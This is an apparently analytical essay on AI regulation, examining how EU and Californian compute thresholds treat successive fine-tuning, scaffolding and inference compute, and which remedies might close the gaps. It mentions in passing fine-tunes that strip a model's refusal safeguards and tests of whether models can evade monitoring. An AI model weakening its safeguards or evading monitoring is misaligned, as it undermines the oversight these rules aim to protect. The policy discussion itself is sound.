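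Several companies modifying a model in turn can together add more compute than its original training used, while each stays below the one-third threshold. For example, if four unrelated companies each add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 3 × 10^25, they add 3.6 × 10^25 in total. The guidelines include no instruction for modifiers to add earlier modifications to their own. If the "original model" means the version each company received, the threshold rises with each modification.

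SB 1047 had no rule for adding up successive fine-tuning by unrelated companies either. But its definition of a "person" included a group acting in concert, which would have made it harder for partners to split up a large training run.

Weakening a model's safeguards can take very little compute and still may significantly change systemic risk, which is part of the European Commission's underlying test for when a modifier becomes a provider. But the Commission also tells companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company would reasonably conclude from this that a small fine-tune brings it no duties as a model provider.

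The guidelines suggest that the original provider should deal with changes below the bar. The Commission partly justifies the bar by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how heavier modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of lighter ones. A provider in the stricter tier should therefore consider, in its own risk assessment, what happens if someone weakens the safeguards. Providers below that tier have mainly documentation and copyright duties, so no one is responsible for assessing the change under the act's rules for models.

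### Measuring the change in behavior

A regulator could test directly whether a modified model behaves differently from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this. One compares the two models' scores across a range of abilities. The other compares their answers question by question, which can reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. For example, two models may both get 70% on a test while failing different questions.

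Because full testing is slow and expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest using facts about the modification, such as its method, compute and amount of data, to predict how much behavior will change. Researchers would first have to test which of these facts predict the change well. The Commission's one-third rule is a simple version that uses only compute.

Direct testing could catch a small fine-tune that weakens safeguards, provided the tests check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. It could also show that some heavy retraining changes little. But a large change in behavior isn't necessarily dangerous. A company that narrows a general model to answering insurance questions may change it greatly and make it safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, because they regard that as a legal and policy choice. They also leave open how much of the software around a model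 the tests should include.

Providers probably won't soon be able to work out in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior. The AI Act relies on similar predictions for high-risk AI systems, where changes that the provider foresaw and assessed beforehand don't count as substantial modifications. A provider of a general-purpose model can test likely modifications before release, but it can't promise that untested ones will be harmless.

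### Sharing the duties

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification creates or increases risks. A small but dangerous change could then count as substantial. They would also have the original provider test the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it. A company adapting a model for mental health advice, for example, would have to check how it responds to users in crisis.

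If the provider keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give both versions the same input and see which one produces the harmful output. Hacker and Holweg argue that if the base model behaves properly under standard tests, the modifier is generally at fault, unless the provider failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. This approach works well for errors that come from the modifier's own data, such as a false accusation the model learned during fine-tuning.

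The test works less well when a modification weakens the model's safeguards. The base model would pass because its safeguards were intact, even though the dangerous ability came from its original training. To assign responsibility fairly in that case, investigators would also need to know whether the original provider had tested how easily others could remove the safeguards.

Hacker and Holweg extend their test to compensation for injured people, which the Commission's guidelines do not cover. They argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They want the same modifications to make a company both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the directive. Small firms would get simpler compliance rules but would still face liability. This would give them a financial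 reason to be careful even where the regulator requires little of them, although liability does little to deter someone who modifies a model anonymously.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that regulators will need to put duties on original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. Modifiers are varied and increasingly numerous, so rules that apply directly to all of them would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. An original developer can influence many modifiers at once, for instance by restricting which modifications its customers may make. Williams and colleagues would still consider direct duties for modifiers who can raise risk to an unacceptable level.

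This is a sensible order for models that developers keep on their own servers, where they can screen fine-tuning data and refuse customers. An original developer that publishes its weights can act only before release, by testing modified versions and deciding whether to publish. Duties on the original developer also do little when a modifier adds substantial new abilities, as in the 9 × 10^24 case, because that developer may have had no reason to assess systemic risk. The AI Office's abandoned rule on combined compute would have put that duty on the modifier, and would have applied only to the few companies able to train at that scale.

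## Whether the laws reach scaffolding and run-time computation

A company can download a model, connect it to a web browser and a program that runs code, and let it work on a problem for hours. The result may be far better than anything the model produces on its own, even though the company has done no training. Critics of compute thresholds argue that the laws miss this kind of capability because scaffolding and inference compute can make a model much more capable while adding little or no training compute.

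The conclusion can mean that the gain never moves a model across the threshold, which is true of every law in the table of statutes above. It can also mean that nobody has a legal duty to assess the stronger system, which depends mostly on whether the law already covered the base model.

### What the critics argue

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the argument most directly, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Hooker writes that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add no training FLOP. Hooker's broader objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites, is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so a threshold written into law will soon be wrong.

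Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, argues that a threshold encourages providers to keep their models just below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Inference compute gives them one way to do this.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, doesn't mention scaffolding or inference compute, though California's governor is often counted among these critics. He warns that smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objects that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold and still doesn't cover the small, specialized models. Its duties are lighter, so unnecessary coverage is less of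 a burden on a developer.

### How much scaffolding and inference compute add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the gains. It defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of a technique such as tool use. If C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to get the same test score, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

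For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, scored higher than the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives this and three other estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
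|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |

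A gain of 10 means that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would score like one trained with 10^26 on that test. The gain may be much smaller on other tests. For example, one method of training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. Their evidence on scaffolding is especially limited, because they looked at three techniques but had enough data to calculate a gain for only one, the agent in the table. The models are also old, so the figures are best read as evidence that large gains were possible by 2023.

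Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can substitute for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. They take these figures from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

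The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), counting each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The studies behind the rule give values from 0.5 to 1, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

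This much inference is affordable for a single important problem. Using ten thousand times the compute of the earlier Llama 3.1 405B answer would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/470,000 of the compute used to train the model. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, that would cost about $80, though the actual cost would be higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

Llama would probably waste most of the extra inference compute. As Ord points out, many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute doesn't help, and a model has to be good at using long stretches of reasoning to get past it. The gains also depend on the task, and are largest where software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to work it out.

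OpenAI's reasoning model o3 performed better when it had more compute at run time. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organization behind a test of abstract visual puzzles, ran a preview version of o3 at two compute settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The gain of about 12 points is real but modest for so much extra compute. Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. That comparison is weaker evidence of what inference compute contributes, because the two models' training also differed.

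The first premise therefore holds for some tasks and some models, but nobody has established how large the effect is. The second holds almost by definition, although training a model to use tools or reason at length does count in Europe and California.

### Leading models below 10^26

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 support the critics' conclusion for a different reason. Most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26 FLOP, because the statement covers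 only "most" of the models.

Under SB 53, then, some of the most capable models in the world may not be frontier models. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models. The European threshold is lower and probably covers more of these models.

Scaffolding doesn't explain these figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes them to algorithmic progress, or better training methods. Reinforcement learning also plays a large part. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by their pretraining loss, meaning their loss before any later training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored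 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small differences mean little.

All of this improvement is in the weights, and the laws count the compute that produced it. But developers now need so little compute that the total stays below 10^26 operations. A rule that counted scaffolding or inference would not solve this problem.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use the threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards the developer needs would then depend on tests of the model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same division and warns against using compute to decide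 whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. But they would count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and developers would otherwise have to repeat the calculation for every fine-tuned version. They would account for enhancements during testing, when evaluators should use fine-tuning and other techniques to bring out as much of the model's ability as they can.

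This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of a harmless model can run the tests and be freed from most of the duties. It is a weaker answer to Hooker, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. Two and a half years later, leading models are below 10^26 operations, so California's legislature has less time than that forecast implied.

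Defenders can also say that the gap is small in practice, because people who build ambitious scaffolds want the best model they can get, and the best models are usually above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues provide some evidence for this, having found that many techniques work only once a model is large enough and that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more. The argument is stronger for the European threshold than for the American ones, given Anthropic's figures.

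### What developers of covered models must test

Once a model is in the EU's stricter tier, its provider must evaluate it and assess its systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, explicitly covers scaffolding. Signatories must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and tools. Their test setup should match both what a relevant attacker could build and the setting in which the provider expects people to use the model. Signatories should also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment.

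That last requirement matters because a developer can test only the scaffolds that exist. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, in case someone finds a better way to use it. No one knows how large the buffer should be, and a gain of 10 would call for a very different buffer than a gain of 100.

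SB 53 is less specific. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets them choose the method, so a company could test its model with elaborate scaffolding or with none. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check what they disclose. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks must be. The state may become stricter. In the headline of a November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the Governor of California promises next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

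### A capable open model just below the threshold

The hardest case for the defenders is a capable open-weight model that falls just short of the European threshold. Suppose a developer trains one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company builds an agent around it that uses 1,000 times the usual inference compute. By Ord's rule, the agent could perform like a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP on tasks that suit it.

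Under EU law, the model's developer needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because open models below the stricter tier are exempt from most documentation duties. The agent company hasn't changed the weights, so it falls far short of the one-third threshold that would make it a model provider. The model is also far below the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's frontier laws, so no one has duties under them. SB 1047 wouldn't have applied either, because its clause on models "combined with other software" covered only copies of models that were already under the bill.

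The European Commission can still place a model in the stricter tier under Article 51 of the AI Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, "the tools it has access to" and the number of users. The mention of tools gives the Commission a reason to look at scaffolding, but it is unclear whether tools added by someone unconnected to the model's provider would count.

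Designation has two weaknesses here. First, the Commission has to notice the model, and it may never notice an agent that a company uses only internally. Second, the duties go to the developer of the base model, which has already published the weights and can't withdraw them. The developer could test for the danger and warn people, or publish the next version differently, but it couldn't make the company using the agent do anything.

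If the base model had been trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, European law would have required its developer to consider agents like this one before release, even if no one had built one yet. Nothing would change in California, because the model would still be below the threshold there.

### The EU's rules on AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software that makes it usable. The agent company is therefore the provider of a system but not of a model. Its duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. If it sells the agent for screening job applicants, the system is high-risk, and the company must manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply.

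Someone who later makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can become its provider too. Under the act, a change is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. New scaffolding can qualify. For example, a customer who let the recruitment agent reject applicants without human review might well become responsible for the whole system. A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

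These rules reach scaffolding more directly than any compute threshold does, but they address different harms. The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, where a mistaken or biased decision can hurt someone. It doesn't include general programming agents, even those that are very good at breaking into computers. The act's rules on systems depend on what a provider says its product is for, while its rules on systemic risk depend on what the model can do. A powerful general-purpose agent built on a model below the compute threshold can therefore be subject to neither.

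### The proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. If enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and regulators start to worry about models as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold should be between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The EU's figure is within that range. A lower threshold would also mean more models to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, about twice as many as will exceed 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November 2026 to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 because it could burden smaller developers and favor the large laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

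Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider inference compute as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests doing this with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Deciding which inference to count is difficult. Adding up everything that users run would mostly measure a model's popularity. Counting the compute spent on each task would be more relevant, but then the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on what a customer asked it to do. Ord objects that such a rule would regulate dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects, which is much harder. The developer couldn't know before release whether the law applied, and a regulator would need to monitor how people use their own computers.

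Ord considers a compromise that would still regulate the model itself. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that was trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would cover the open model in the example if its developer had trained it to reason at length. But that kind of training has become so common that the lower threshold would soon be the effective one.

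A capability trigger would cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of compute. It comes closest to what Newsom asked for in 2024, and it is the only one of these remedies that could cover a small specialized model. Kaplan also favors measuring capabilities, but as a way for laboratories to pace their own progress. Kaplan's proposal combines tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems, with outside evaluators observing.

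The main drawback is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. Testing is practical for a few dozen large models but not for the tens of thousands of variants on a model-sharing site. The result also depends on the scaffold and inference budget the tester chooses, so the problem of accounting for scaffolding and run-time computation remains. A developer could avoid coverage by testing the model badly.

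Legislators could instead regulate companies above a certain size, whatever the compute behind each model. SB 53 already has a revenue test for its heaviest duties, but it applies only to developers that first meet the compute test. Without the compute test, the law would cover Anthropic's most capable models even when they are below 10^26. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test would remain effective as training methods improve. Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among California's open questions, so the state could conceivably make this change. The drawback is that the law would impose no duties on a small laboratory with a dangerous model or on the company that built the agent.
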